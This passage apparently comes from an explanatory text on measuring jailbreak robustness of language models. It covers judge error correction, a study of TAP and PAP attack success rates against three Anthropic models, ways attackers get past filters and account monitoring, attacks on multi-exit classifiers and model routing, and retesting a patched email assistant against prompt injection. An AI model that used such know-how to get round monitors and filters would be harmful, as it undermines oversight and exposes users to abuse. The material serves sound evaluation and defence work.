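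An evaluator who knows the judge's true positive rate (t) and false positive rate (f) for each system can calculate the true attack success rate as (measured rate − f) / (t − f). In practice, estimating t and f means having people label a sample of replies from each system and each attack, because both can change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each target model.

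Small test sets add uncertainty. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is 23%.

A good comparison of systems X and Y uses the same test cases and number of attempts for both, and runs a separate search against each. Replaying attacks developed on X would favour Y. Equal effort is harder to define, because an evaluator might give both searches the same number of queries after spending a month adapting the method to X and an afternoon adapting it to Y. It helps to report the time spent on adaptation as well as the computing budget.

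The evaluator should also plot attack success against budget for each system, because the ranking may change as the budget grows. This happened with the ordinary and safety-trained Qwen models under PAIR. If X does worse at every budget and under several different attacks, the ranking is fairly well supported, although a new attack could still reverse it.

### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

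In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence compared three Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The attacker was an open-weight language model without the usual safety restrictions, and it could see only the text the targets returned.

Two attacks, TAP and PAP, targeted all three models with the same 7,826 harmful requests. TAP explores a tree of rewritten requests and uses the target's replies to decide which branches to pursue. PAP rewrites each request once, using a persuasive technique such as an appeal to authority, and gets no feedback. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and five judge models from different companies reviewed them. Franco counted a success only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful.

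| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success rate, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| TAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| PAP, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

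Overall, attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, at about three times the rate for its predecessor. Franco also calculated the rates without empty replies, which can't be harmful, to separate refusal from robustness. Under TAP, this almost eliminated the gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so Fable 5's lower original rate came mostly from its more frequent empty replies. Under PAP, large differences remained. Franco concludes that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, not search.

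This separation is useful, but it removes only silence, not written refusals, which count as replies. The models also replied to different sets of attempts, and those that Fable 5 answered may have been more or less likely to succeed than the rest. Silence does protect against harmful requests, so the unadjusted rates are still the right measure of how often an attack works. How much silence makes the model less useful depends on how often the model also ignores harmless requests, which this test didn't include.

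The increase in attack success from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is less certain than it appears, because Franco tested Fable 5.1 in a later round with a different attacking model. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts, whereas the increase was much larger for PAP. This argument isn't strong, because PAP depends on one well-written message, so a better writer might help it more than it helps TAP, which can correct its mistakes as it searches. Franco also writes that the gap under TAP was zero once empty replies were removed, but he reports rates of 9.74% and 12.07%. He trusts the direction of the change more than its size, and says that rerunning the test on Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the question.

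The ranking also depends partly on the judges. Fable 5 had the lowest success rate however many of the five judges had to agree. Fable 5.1 had the highest rate if at least three had to agree, but Opus 4.8 had the highest if one or two were enough. No one checked the results by hand on a large scale. Franco read a small sample and found that some replies began with a refusal and then supplied the harmful information, so anyone who checked only the opening lines would have marked them as safe.

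Whatever caused the overall increase, the results for Fable 5 didn't hold for Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate on requests related to child safety fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, while PAP's overall rate rose from 0.42% to 7.63%. A company that had tested its product with Fable 5 would need to test it again after upgrading, and one overall score might not show the change that matters to its users.

### From the frozen copy to the deployed service

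Franco tested the models without the system prompts, filters and monitoring that a product may add, and expects these to lower the success rate. How much they lower it depends on whether the attacker can adapt to them. If a filter blocks nine out of ten successful attacks, a 20% success rate falls to 2% for an attacker who ignores the filter. An attacker who can query the whole service will look for attacks that also pass the filter. Nasr and colleagues could still get past detectors when they combined several of them.

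Monitoring can stop an attacker before the search finishes. If the operator closes an account after 50 suspicious requests, an attack that takes 2,000 queries to find may never succeed from that account. An evaluator can include this in the test by ending each search when the service would have intervened. But attackers may have several accounts, or may search on a copy of the model and use the service only for the finished attack.

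Query limits also affect some attacks much more than others. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG typically needs 256,000 queries to optimise a short string (500 steps of 512 queries each). At 1,000 queries a day, that would take more than eight months. But about half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came in the first of its three steps, so the same limit would do little to stop them.

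A real attacker may know less about the defence than the evaluator does, but keeping the defence secret is unreliable protection. Attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of how it worked.

A defender with frozen weights may still behave less predictably in use than in the test. *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers that can answer at several depths, called exits. Answering from an early exit saves computation. The classifier may use one exit or average several, and an attack generally works best if it targets exactly the exits that produce the answer.

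Earlier evaluations used a fixed recipe to choose which exits to attack, and often missed the exits the classifier was using. In one test, the classifier always answered from the third of its four exits. Under AutoAttack, the strongest of three standard recipes left it with 55.92% accuracy. Aiming the same attack at the third exit reduced accuracy to 42.40%, so more than 13 points of apparent robustness came from attacking the wrong part of the network.

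When the classifier chooses its exits at random, Xu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the probabilities but not which exits will be chosen. Four exits can form 15 combinations, and the researchers estimate a table of the classifier's accuracy for each combination the attacker might target and each one the defender might use. They then average over the defender's probabilities and target the combination with the lowest expected accuracy. This is a best response to the defender's mixture, at least among the attacks in the table. Against a five-exit classifier that used its third or fifth exit with equal probability, this attack lowered accuracy to 40.70%, compared with 43.42% for the best standard recipe.

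The researchers also used the table to find the defender's equilibrium mixture. For a four-exit classifier under a weaker attack, the mixture achieved 52.77% accuracy, compared with 50.65% for a fixed exit. The gain is small and assumes that the attacker makes one attempt per image. An attacker who can keep trying may eventually get a favourable draw, as with other random defences.

A service that sends some requests to a small language model and others to a large one raises the same problem. Suppose the large model handles a random 30% of requests, and an attack always works on it but never on the small model. Testing the two models separately would give success rates of 100% and 0%, but the attack would work on the service 30% of the time on the first try, and on about 83% of targets within five independent tries. An evaluator should therefore test the rule that chooses between the models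 as well as the models themselves, and give the attacker a realistic number of attempts.

### After the developer blocks the attack

Once an evaluator reports a successful attack, the developer can usually stop it. The email assistant's developer might add a filter for the email's wording or train the model to ignore similar messages. If the same email fails when sent again, the patch has blocked that email. But the assistant may still have the underlying weakness of sometimes treating a stranger's text as an instruction, which a differently worded email could exploit.

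In a better retest, the evaluator freezes the patched version, reruns the old attack, and then runs new searches with at least the original budget and full knowledge of the patch. Some of these searches should start from the old attack, to look for small changes that get around the patch, and others should start from scratch with a different method. The evaluator should also run the new searches on the unpatched version, to check that they can find the known weakness.

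Suppose a search broke the old version in nine of ten runs but failed in all ten independent runs against the patched version. The patch has clearly made this search less effective, but by the same calculation used for failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still about 26% per run. Thirty failed runs would lower that bound to about 10%. Neither bound applies to a different kind of search. The evaluator should also check that the patched assistant still handles ordinary mail.

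The developer can sometimes prevent the harm without removing the weakness, for instance by making a mail program send only to approved addresses. To test this kind of patch, the evaluator should attack the rule itself, for example by trying to get a new address onto the approved list.
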